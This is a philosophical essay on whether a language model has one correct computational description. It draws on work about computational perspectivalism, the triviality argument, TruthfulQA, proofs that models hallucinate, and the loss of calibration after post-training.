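The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2013 that interests have a more substantial role. Parts and causes are objective, he holds, but what we choose to explain determines which parts matter. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, illustrates the idea with a laptop. We divide it into transistors and memory to explain how it computes, or into the parts that produce heat and the fans that remove it to explain how it gets rid of heat, and both divisions capture real causes.

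Choosing a function doesn't guarantee that a matching mechanism exists. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* gives the example of the ancient physician Galen, who thought the heart shunted clean blood past waste-carrying blood, and so took its central wall for a filter. He was wrong about the wall, whatever his interests were. William Harvey later compared the heart to a pump, which made sense of its muscles.

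Craver thinks interests settle what a thing is *supposed* to do. In his view, the world contains causes but no purposes, so a heart attack is a malfunction only to someone who cares about circulation. By the same reasoning, an output of 9706 for 347 × 28 is an error only because somebody wants the product.

Craver also believes that mechanisms really do nest, with the parts at each level making up the wholes at the next. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* objects that if our interests select the mechanism, they also select what counts as a part or a whole, so Craver can't confine their influence to functions. The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect their neighbors through electric fields instead of synapses. Its mechanism cuts across the levels of the more familiar mechanism for synaptic firing.

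This objection affects the idea that the four descriptions are nested, with the network predicting text by playing the Assistant, who answers by multiplying. If the objection is right, someone who starts from a different capacity may find a different nesting, so a monist couldn't identify the one correct description just by choosing the one at the top.

### One gate, two functions

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst extends Craver's view to computation. For Dewhurst, a mechanism has the function of computing only where this helps to explain something, and one mechanism can compute several functions at once. A simple case is the circuit that Shagrir used against Egan, which outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and otherwise outputs 0:

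| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function** | | AND | OR |

Both readings fit the circuit equally well. Engineers usually let the high voltage mean 1, but it meant 0 in some early electronic computers, as Curtis-Trudel notes in *Computation in Context*.

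Dewhurst thinks physical structure still rules out most descriptions. Suppose a chip responds to 2.5 volts exactly as it does to 0 volts. We may label both voltages 0 or both 1, but we can't group 2.5 volts with 5 volts, because the chip responds to them differently.

The same thing can happen with a tiny language model trained only on sentences such as "true and false is false", even though its tokens, unlike voltages, already have public meanings. If we let "true" mean false, "false" mean true and "and" mean or, the sentence means "false or true is true", which is also correct. Every line of the truth table stays correct under this swap, so the network, like the gate, can be described as computing either "and" or "or".

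A real language model also writes recipes. If "and" meant "or", "add the eggs and the flour" would be a bad instruction, and much of the model's other writing would be wrong in the same way. The words get their meanings from public usage, not from whoever is studying the network, so a researcher who decided that "and" meant "or" would be misreading the model.

The ambiguity can arise again inside the network, where activations have no agreed meaning. A hidden unit that is active only when two others are both active computes AND if activity means true, and OR if it means false. This mostly affects descriptions of the algorithm.

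The output probabilities look like a more serious case, but evidence can distinguish their two readings, which isn't possible with the gate. If a network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Poland, one researcher may read the number as a forecast that 70% of writers would say "Warsaw", and another as 70% confidence that Warsaw is the capital. The first reading suits the objective description and the second suits the task description. If the capital moved to Kraków and writers were slow to notice, 0.7 could be an excellent forecast of what they would write but far too much confidence that Warsaw is the capital.

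### The argument that everything computes everything

If interests have too much freedom, computational descriptions may stop telling us anything. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued around 1990 that this had already happened. Their argument, in outline, has five steps:

1. A physical system carries out a computation if we can match its physical states to the states of the computation so that both go through the same changes.
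2. Any ordinary object, such as a rock in the sun, passes through an enormous number of physical states.
3. We may group and label those states however we like. For any computation, we can therefore give the rock's state at each moment whatever label the computation requires.
4. So the rock carries out every computation, as does every other sufficiently complex object.
5. A description that is true of everything can't explain why one thing behaves differently from another, so computational descriptions are trivial.

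The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label these states 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to be a NOT gate that keeps receiving its own output as input.

Curtis-Trudel explains what science would lose if the conclusion were true. Suppose a laptop's sorting time grows as *n*² for a list of *n* numbers. We could explain this by saying that it runs selection sort rather than mergesort, whose time grows as *n* log *n*. For a thousand numbers, selection sort takes roughly a million steps, compared with roughly ten thousand for mergesort. If everything ran both algorithms, the laptop would too, and this explanation would fail.

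Putnam and Searle's argument, unlike Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible maps, also applies to systems that don't solve the task, so it would imply that even a rock plays the Assistant.

Most philosophers respond by limiting which matches count. One popular limit is that a match must fit the system's causal structure. The rock goes from temperature T to T+1 because the sun warms it, not because it was at T. In the evening, a rock at T would cool down instead. A real NOT gate would respond in the same way at any hour. Swapping activations in a neural network tests for this kind of fit, because it shows what the network would have done in a different state.

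According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) add the requirement that we learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from the physical state as from its label. The rock fails this test because we can tell from its temperature, but not from the label "0", whether it is in the first 0 or the second.

The philosopher Paul Schweizer proposed more practical requirements, and Coelho Mollo discusses three of them:

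- **A gain in knowledge.** Describing digestion as computation probably wouldn't help us predict anything about a stomach that its chemistry doesn't already tell us.
- **Versatility and reliability.** A lamp might reliably compute the identity function, with the switch as input and the light as output, but that is all it does.
- **Control by intervention.** If we change the states that the description mentions, the computation should change in a predictable way.

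Several descriptions of one language model can meet these requirements. "Answers questions" helps a user predict the reply to a question nobody has asked before. Researchers have changed a model's task by adding a function vector and its character by adding a persona vector, so descriptions of the task and of the character both allow some control. "Multiplies" has a harder time meeting the reliability requirement when a small model gets many products wrong. The requirements exclude the rock, but they weren't designed to leave exactly one description.

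### Thin and thick perspectives

Coelho Mollo thinks much of the trouble comes from treating a perspective as one person's passing interest, which is a thin perspective. For example, a teacher may call a lamp a computer to illustrate a mathematical point, and hardly anything limits what the teacher may say. We could describe any device from thin perspectives as correctly computing one function while failing to compute countless others, so the idea of an error would be meaningless.

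A thick perspective belongs to a scientific community, with its theories, methods and standards for judging results. For example, neuroscientists might propose that part of the visual system extracts contours from shadows, and then look for the mechanism. If they found it, they would have grounds for saying that an animal whose visual system did something else with the shadows was miscomputing. A single neuroscientist could not change that judgment just by having different interests.

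Some perspectives on language models are thicker than others. People who train models share a formula for the loss and can agree on how well a network predicts a given text. Researchers who study the insides of networks share methods but still disagree about which maps between activations and algorithms to allow. Research on the Assistant's character is newer and has no settled standard for determining what the Assistant would say, independent of what the network writes. Appealing to thick perspectives therefore supports the objective description more firmly than the character description, at least for now.

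When thick perspectives give incompatible answers, Coelho Mollo expects scientists to compare them by the usual criteria for choosing between theories. This leaves open the possibility that two perspectives explain different facts, so that scientists don't need to choose between them.

### Coelho Mollo's dilemma

Coelho Mollo accepts that thick perspectives can avoid triviality and leave room for error, but he asks whether they reveal facts that don't depend on anyone's perspective.

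If the facts that a perspective reveals hold independently of it, perspectivalism is harmless, since everyone agrees that scientists need concepts, instruments and interests to discover anything. But the perspectivalist still has to say whether these facts include what a system is supposed to compute. If they don't, only causal structure remains, and the view becomes the causal theory of computation that David Chalmers defends. Coelho Mollo objects that this theory can't explain miscomputation, because a causal structure can't succeed or fail. If the facts do include what the system is supposed to compute, the view becomes a teleological theory, which perspectivalists such as Dewhurst wanted to avoid.

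A bolder perspectivalist can say that the standard of correctness, or the computation itself, exists only relative to a perspective. Schweizer holds that nothing in the physical world really computes, though it is often useful to talk as if something did. Coelho Mollo asks why such talk is useful. If it is useful because it captures how a system reliably turns inputs into suitable outputs, then it describes something real. Otherwise, we have no explanation of why computational explanations work so well. Someone could also say that talk of electrons and genes is useful but not literally true, but that would be a view about science in general, not computation in particular.

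The last option is that computation is real but depends on perspectives to exist, much as money depends on people treating it as money. Coelho Mollo thinks computation is the wrong kind of thing to exist in this way. He also objects that both bold views rule out, without any evidence, the hypothesis that thinking is a kind of computation, because a thinker would have to take a perspective before there could be any computation.

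This complaint has little force against perspectivalism about language models alone, because the observers are people, not networks. The comparison with money also works better for language models than for brains, because a string of tokens is a question only because a community uses such strings to ask things. Coelho Mollo's own theory can allow for this. He accepts that an artifact's function may depend on what its designers and users intended, and points out that there are facts about those intentions. Whether a network answers questions could therefore depend on the people who built and use it without depending on the person who describes it. A historian in the next century who had no use for the answers could still find out that people had built the network to give them.

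### Replies to the dilemma

Perspectivalists could accept the causal theory and treat errors as departures from a standard we supply. Dewhurst seems close to this position. An engineer trying to fix a network that writes 9706 already knows what the product should be, and doesn't need the network to have a purpose of its own. Such a standard may be enough for engineering, but Coelho Mollo thinks it isn't enough for science, because computer scientists and psychiatrists use miscomputation to explain what goes wrong, not just to say that a system didn't do what they wanted.

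Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends haptic realism, a view that would answer the second half of the dilemma. It holds that scientific knowledge is more like touching something than seeing it. A person picking a peach handles it differently from a person testing whether it is ripe, and learns something different, though the peach limits what either can find. Similarly, researchers who want to treat memory loss will model the hippocampus differently from researchers who want to build artificial agents. On this view, a model succeeds if it strikes a workable compromise between the brain's complexity and what people can understand and want to do, even if it doesn't match a computation that was already in the brain.

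Chirimuuta's case rests partly on how much brains vary and change. No two neurons are exactly alike, and an animal's brain changes with its experience in the laboratory. A trained network's weights, by contrast, stay fixed, and a researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times and record every activation. Engineers also built the network to carry out specified arithmetic, so "computes $p_\theta$" describes it almost literally.

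Even $p_\theta$ is slightly idealized, because chips round numbers. The online version of *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* gives the example of 1/3, which a computer may store as 0.333333343. Haptic realism is more useful for the simpler descriptions, because nobody can think about billions of weights at once, so people have to decide what to leave out. But that decision isn't always entirely up to them. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies their formula used, their network became slightly better at addition. This would be surprising if the pattern came largely from the researchers' need for a simple description.

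Curtis-Trudel makes this relativity much less puzzling by comparing it to counting. In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting. The same pile can be one deck and fifty-two cards. This doesn't make counting trivial or contradictory, because "how many decks?" and "how many cards?" are different questions, each with one right answer.

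Curtis-Trudel thinks computation works the same way. A system implements a computation relative to a labeling scheme, which groups physical states into types and assigns a value to each type. Perhaps a rock implements every computation under some scheme or other, but under any one scheme it implements only what that scheme and the physical facts allow, which we can find out by experiment. There are often good reasons for choosing a particular scheme. Engineers design circuits with two stable voltages, so it makes sense to group the states around those voltages. For a brain, the scheme has to fit what is known about behavior and neurons, and if several schemes fit, scientists may choose among them for convenience. Curtis-Trudel admits that scientists who use different schemes will sometimes talk past one another, and recommends that they say which one they are using.

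This explains why computational explanations work without making computation depend on an observer. But it seems doubtful that the result is still perspectivalism, because "There is one deck on the table" is true even for a person who cares only about cards. Our interests determine whether we count decks or cards, but not how many of each are on the table. If the four descriptions are like these counts, a pluralist can accept several as true without making any of them relative to who is asking.

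### What each view would admit

Most of these philosophers were writing about brains and ordinary computers, so applying their views to the four descriptions takes some extrapolation:

| View | Descriptions it would probably admit |
|---|---|
| McClamrock | All four, as answers about different scales or contexts |
| Bechtel and Shagrir | Any that explains why the function suits a task in the environment, which "computes $p_\theta$" doesn't do by itself |
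| Craver | All four, each for someone who wants to explain the matching capacity |
| Dewhurst | The function description, under any labeling that fits the physical structure, and the others if someone can state them as computations |
| Chirimuuta | All four, as simplifications that serve a purpose |
| Curtis-Trudel | Any that someone can state as a computation under a fixed labeling scheme |
| Coelho Mollo | Those that capture what design, selection or use has given the network to do |

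In every row, the objective description has to mean that the network predicts text well because training shaped it to, since the finished network doesn't lower a loss.

Coelho Mollo rejects perspectivalism without being a monist. He and Millière assign two functions to language models, predicting tokens and producing true statements, and a model has both whether an engineer or a user is asking. So a pluralist can accept several correct descriptions without making their truth depend on who is asking, and a monist who refutes perspectivalism must still answer the other pluralists.

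The deck of cards is a less helpful comparison when descriptions include standards of success. Fifty-two cards make up one deck, so the two counts are always consistent. Predicting what people write doesn't guarantee telling the truth, so one reply can meet the first standard and fail the second.

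## When do two descriptions of one network conflict?

Suppose a device takes a whole number and displays its remainder after division by 6. Given 10, it displays 4, which shows that the number was even and that it leaves 1 after division by 3. The device can therefore also be described as giving parity, or as giving remainders modulo 3. Neither description implies the other, since 1 and 4 match modulo 3 but not in parity, while 2 and 4 match in parity but not modulo 3. But the two can't contradict each other, because both follow from the fact that the device gives remainders modulo 6.

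The descriptions "gives remainders modulo 6" and "gives remainders modulo 7" conflict. They agree on the numbers from 0 to 5, so someone who had tried only those numbers would have no evidence for one over the other. They disagree on every number from 6 to 41. For example, the remainder of 6 is 0 modulo 6 but 6 modulo 7. A single test in that range would be enough to decide between them.

Suppose an engineer built the device by turning its dials at random and keeping whichever settings passed more tests. This account of how the device came to work is about something different from an account of what it does today. The history may be evidence about the present behavior, but both accounts can be true even if no more detailed description implies them both.

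### The four descriptions in pairs

If "minimizes cross-entropy" refers to the training process, it has a different subject from each of the other three descriptions and conflicts with none of them. The amended version, on which the finished network predicts text well, is about the same system as the others. With that version, and with the function description in its wide form, the six pairs come out as follows:

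| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts text / computes $p_\theta$ | Compatible | The network's probabilities determine how well it predicts any given text |
| Answers questions / computes $p_\theta$ | Compatible | The probabilities and a sampling rule determine what it answers |
| Plays the Assistant / computes $p_\theta$ | Compatible | The probabilities and a sampling rule determine the Assistant's lines |
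| Predicts text / answers questions | Rivals | They part where people often write something false |
| Predicts text / plays the Assistant | Compatible in a base model, rivals in a finished assistant | A base model identifies speakers to predict them, but a finished assistant favors the Assistant's preferred task even when predicting a coin flip |
| Answers questions / plays the Assistant | Rivals | They part where the Assistant would decline to answer |

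The narrow function description, "multiplies", is compatible with "answers questions" when the question asks for a product. It conflicts with "predicts text" wherever the product is likely to be misprinted.

Unlike the remainder descriptions, the rival descriptions in the table also set standards. "Answers questions" covers what the network should output as well as what it does output. Two descriptions of this kind can set standards for the same network even if no network could meet both. Similarly, no device can give remainders both modulo 6 and modulo 7, but two people can each want a different one from the same device. Its output for 6 will then be wrong for at least one of them, because one wants 0 and the other wants 6.

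### Two standards for one sentence

Suppose that 70% of texts that ask what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot correctly answer that nothing much happens. The other 30% repeat the common error that you will get arthritis. As in the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee", the best predictor gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its cross-entropy is about 0.611.

A network that answers questions should put nearly all its probability on the truth. If it gives the truth 0.99 and the error 0.01, its cross-entropy on the same texts is

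$$-0.7\ln 0.99 - 0.3\ln 0.01 \approx 1.389$$

A network with more than double the loss is a much worse predictor, and a perfect answerer, which gives the error no probability, would have an infinite loss. Giving arthritis a probability of 0.3 is exactly right as a prediction but a miscomputation as an answer, so no network is ideal by both standards.

Always picking the most probable continuation would avoid the error here, but only because most of the texts are correct. If 70% of the texts mentioned arthritis, the same rule would repeat the error every time.

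### Common errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this conflict. It distinguishes two reasons why a language model might give a false answer. The first is that the model predicts text poorly. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. Hardly anyone would write 14812 there, so the reply is a bad prediction as well as a wrong answer, and a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes. The second reason is that the false answer is likely in the training text. A better predictor should produce more of these "imitative falsehoods".

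The benchmark has 817 questions, on topics from health to conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the false answers. The largest models were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

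The researchers wrote many of the questions by trial and error and dropped those that GPT-3 reliably got right, so some may exploit weaknesses other than imitation. But the larger models did better on questions of the same form that didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that the misconceptions were the problem. A model could also easily be truthful without being informative, since "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

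Those models had mostly learned from text alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, but much higher after post-training. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the post-training data included the questions. Still, these scores are roughly what we would expect if pretraining favors the common answer and later training can favor the true one.

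### Falsehoods from true texts

A conflict like the one in the knuckle example could remain even if developers removed every false sentence from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model trained on text with no falsehoods would usually still produce them.

Their proof turns the network into a judge. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and let the training distribution *p* contain only valid statements. The network's own distribution is *p̂*, so its error rate is err = *p̂*(*E*). Half the statements in a test come from *p*, and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*. The judge accepts a statement if the network gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *A* is the set of accepted statements and err_iiv is the judge's error rate (for "Is it valid?"), then

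$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

The proof bounds twice the judge's error rate, which is the fraction of errors it accepts plus the fraction of training text it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the fraction of errors accepted is at most the network's probability of writing an accepted error. The fraction of training text rejected is at most δ more than the network's probability of writing something the judge would reject. That probability is split between errors and valid statements, and the rejected valid statements have a probability of at most 1/|*E*| each, so at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

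If the training text never mentions a person's birthday and the only possible replies are the 365 dates, one reply is valid and 364 are errors. A network with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half the test. Since δ is 0 here, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The network actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

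The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, and training on cross-entropy tends to make it small. Suppose the probability of every accepted statement is multiplied by a number *s*, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the steepness of the loss at *s* = 1. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in *s* would lower the loss, so training should already have made that change if the network is flexible enough.

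A network that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the text always states a date, its δ is 1, the largest possible. Under the theorem, then, a network can avoid falsehoods about such facts only if it predicts badly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier linked the error rate to facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how many the text leaves out.

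If the text contains no errors, a network that matched *p* exactly would never write a falsehood, so the two ideals would agree. They conflict here only when the network lacks information. In that case, the best prediction spreads probability over the dates, but the best answer is "I don't know." With the knuckles, the ideals conflict even for a network with complete information about both what people write and what is true.

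Even "answers questions" can cover more than one standard. Most exams for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. They propose stating a confidence target instead. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A network that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain, whereas under the usual scoring it should answer.

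### Calibration before and after post-training

A network is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The standard for a predictor is slightly different, because its probabilities are for what the text will say, not for what is true. The ideal predictor gives only 0.7 to a fact about knuckles, even though it may have strong evidence for that fact. But on exam questions, the text after "Answer:" is usually the right letter, so predicting the text and judging the truth call for the same probabilities. A loss of calibration on exams is therefore evidence that the network has moved away from prediction.

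OpenAI found such a loss in GPT-4. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the post-training that made the model more truthful made this match much worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a broad multiple-choice exam. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A group with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 80% has a gap of 0.15.

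| Model | Accuracy, base → finished | Calibration error, base → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from post-training itself, and the chat format added a little more. The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it, by an average of about 16 percentage points on one measure. The source of an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct, so this difference is an error if the model is judged as a question answerer, though self-assurance might suit the Assistant character.

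An example shows why rewards for correct answers have this effect. Suppose that, given a network's information, A is correct with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the network chooses A with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Cross-entropy on the correct answers is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The reward therefore favors complete confidence in A, even though the network has no more information than before.

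Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even as it solved more problems. They also prove that when a network is overconfident and its more confident responses tend to be correct, changing the weights to raise accuracy works against changing them to improve calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the general pattern to developers optimizing for accuracy without measuring calibration.

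Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions on a harder exam. They used three measures: the average probability of the tokens in the whole response, the model's stated confidence score, and the amount of hedging. The average over a whole response depends heavily on wording, so it can improve while the probability of the answer gets less accurate. The results for stated scores are harder to reconcile, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that those were also worse after post-training. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a score for every option, including the wrong ones, whereas Tao and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had given. So post-training probably distorts the probabilities of answers, but it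 may still teach a model to talk about its uncertainty more sensibly.

Some researchers have reduced the conflict by giving the two jobs to separate outputs. Ma and colleagues had the network state its confidence after its answer, and rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence separately. The network solved about as many problems as one trained for correctness alone, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a related method with a single reward for both the answer and the confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that derives confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, and reports that accuracy and calibration improved together. In these systems the probability of the answer no longer has to serve as a forecast, so a network can commit to one answer and still report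 70% confidence.

### Attaching each error to a description

Separate outputs help only where someone has set them up. When one output has to meet two standards, a pluralist can say that it is an error under one description but not under the other. A scribe, for example, can correctly copy a false sentence. Similarly, the network's probability of 0.3 for arthritis is correct as a prediction but bad as an answer. There is no contradiction, because being correct as a prediction is a different property from being correct as an answer.

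This makes errors too easy to find. A device that gives remainders modulo 6 fails to give remainders modulo 7, and it also fails to tell the time. Coelho Mollo objected to thin perspectives because a notion of miscomputation that covers all such failures is empty. The pluralist therefore has to explain which standards apply to a network, and can do so by appealing to selection, design and use. Nobody built, adjusted or used the device to tell the time, so that standard does not apply to it. Developers trained a typical assistant first to predict text and then to give good answers, and its users want answers, so there is some reason to judge it by both standards.

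### Ranking the standards

A monist might accept that both standards have a history but insist that one outranks the other. For a finished assistant, the obvious candidate is answering. Developers accept worse predictions to get better answers, as the calibration figures show, and they wouldn't accept the reverse.

But the ranking depends on what the descriptions are used for. A researcher who wants to know how many people believe the story about knuckles needs the 0.3, and would be badly misled by the answerer's 0.01. The ranking also depends on whether we base it on what the developers intended or on what they selected for. Developers may intend their assistant to admit ignorance, but if they keep whichever version scores best on tests that reward guessing, they select for guessing. Honesty would then rank first if we went by intention, but test scores would rank first if we went by selection.

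Training often weighs standards against each other instead of ranking them. For example, suppose a network starts with the ideal predictor's probabilities, 0.7 for the truth and 0.3 for the error. It is then trained with a reward of 1 for the true answer, 0 for the false one, and a penalty of strength β = 0.5 for moving away from its starting point. The formula for such training shows that the best network gives the truth a probability of about 0.945 and the error about 0.055. Its cross-entropy on the original texts is about 0.911, between the predictor's 0.611 and the answerer's 1.389. This network is optimal for the combined objective but not for either standard alone.

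Ranking two standards only establishes which should take priority. If a captain and a sergeant give a soldier conflicting orders, the soldier should follow the captain's, but the sergeant has still given an order. A monist, who holds that a network has only one correct computational-level description, needs the stronger claim that the lower-ranked description is false of the network.

### Competing on prediction

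One could establish that claim by comparing how well each description predicts what the network does and keeping the best one, much as Coelho Mollo expects rival scientific frameworks to compete. The objective description has done well in such comparisons, correctly predicting errors on improbable answers. A newer example concerns calibration.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether networks are calibrated about the meaning of an answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Nobody trains a base model for this. But if a network were 70% confident on some set of questions and right on only 60%, making every wording of its favored answer slightly less probable on those questions would lower its cross-entropy, so pretraining should already have made that correction. This requires the network to be able to estimate,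 before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer.

The researchers therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly. They had no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, or when a model reasons at length and can't predict its answer in advance. They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, drawing 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion weights. Many finished models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences did not. Base models that reasoned at length about school mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost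 always right but made up well under 100% of the replies.

The description "answers questions as well as it can" doesn't predict this pattern, since a good answerer would not give its second-best answer 30% of the time. So the objective description is better for base models that answer directly. It does much worse for models trained on preferences, and Nakkiran and colleagues could predict where it would likely stop working.

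Comparing predictions in this way can decide between rival claims about what a network does, as testing the number 6 decides between two kinds of remainder, but it can't decide what the network is supposed to do. If a broken calculator shows 7 whatever keys are pressed, the description that best predicts it is "always shows 7". The calculator fits that description perfectly, but it is still broken. If the most predictive description always set the standard, a network could hardly ever miscompute, because any consistent failure would become part of its function. A network that often answers falsely may still be a question-answerer, though a poor one, even if another description predicts its outputs better.

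### Can a pluralist say that a model is wrong?

If an output is an error only relative to a description of the network, a company might excuse any falsehood by pointing out that its network had predicted the text well. For example, if a hospital's assistant told a patient that cracking her knuckles would give her arthritis, the company could reply that 30% of writers would have said the same.

The pluralist can agree that the prediction was good and still reject this excuse. What the assistant told the patient is false whatever the network's function is, just as the scribe's sentence is false however well he copied it. The reply also failed as an answer, and the hospital was using the assistant to answer patients. The company has defended the network by how well it predicts, a standard the patient had no reason to care about.

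The pluralist gives up the claim that the network went wrong independently of all its functions. This seems a small loss, because the relevant function is often understood without being named, as when a doctor says that a heart is failing without adding "as a pump".

Some monists are in a worse position. A monist who takes answering to be the network's only function can easily call the reply an error, but has to explain why the probability of 0.3 was so useful to the researcher studying popular beliefs. A monist whose only standard is the combined training objective has to accept that the ideal network in the earlier calculation computes exactly what it should. That network still gives arthritis a probability of 0.055, so at temperature 1 about one patient in eighteen would receive the reply that she will get arthritis.
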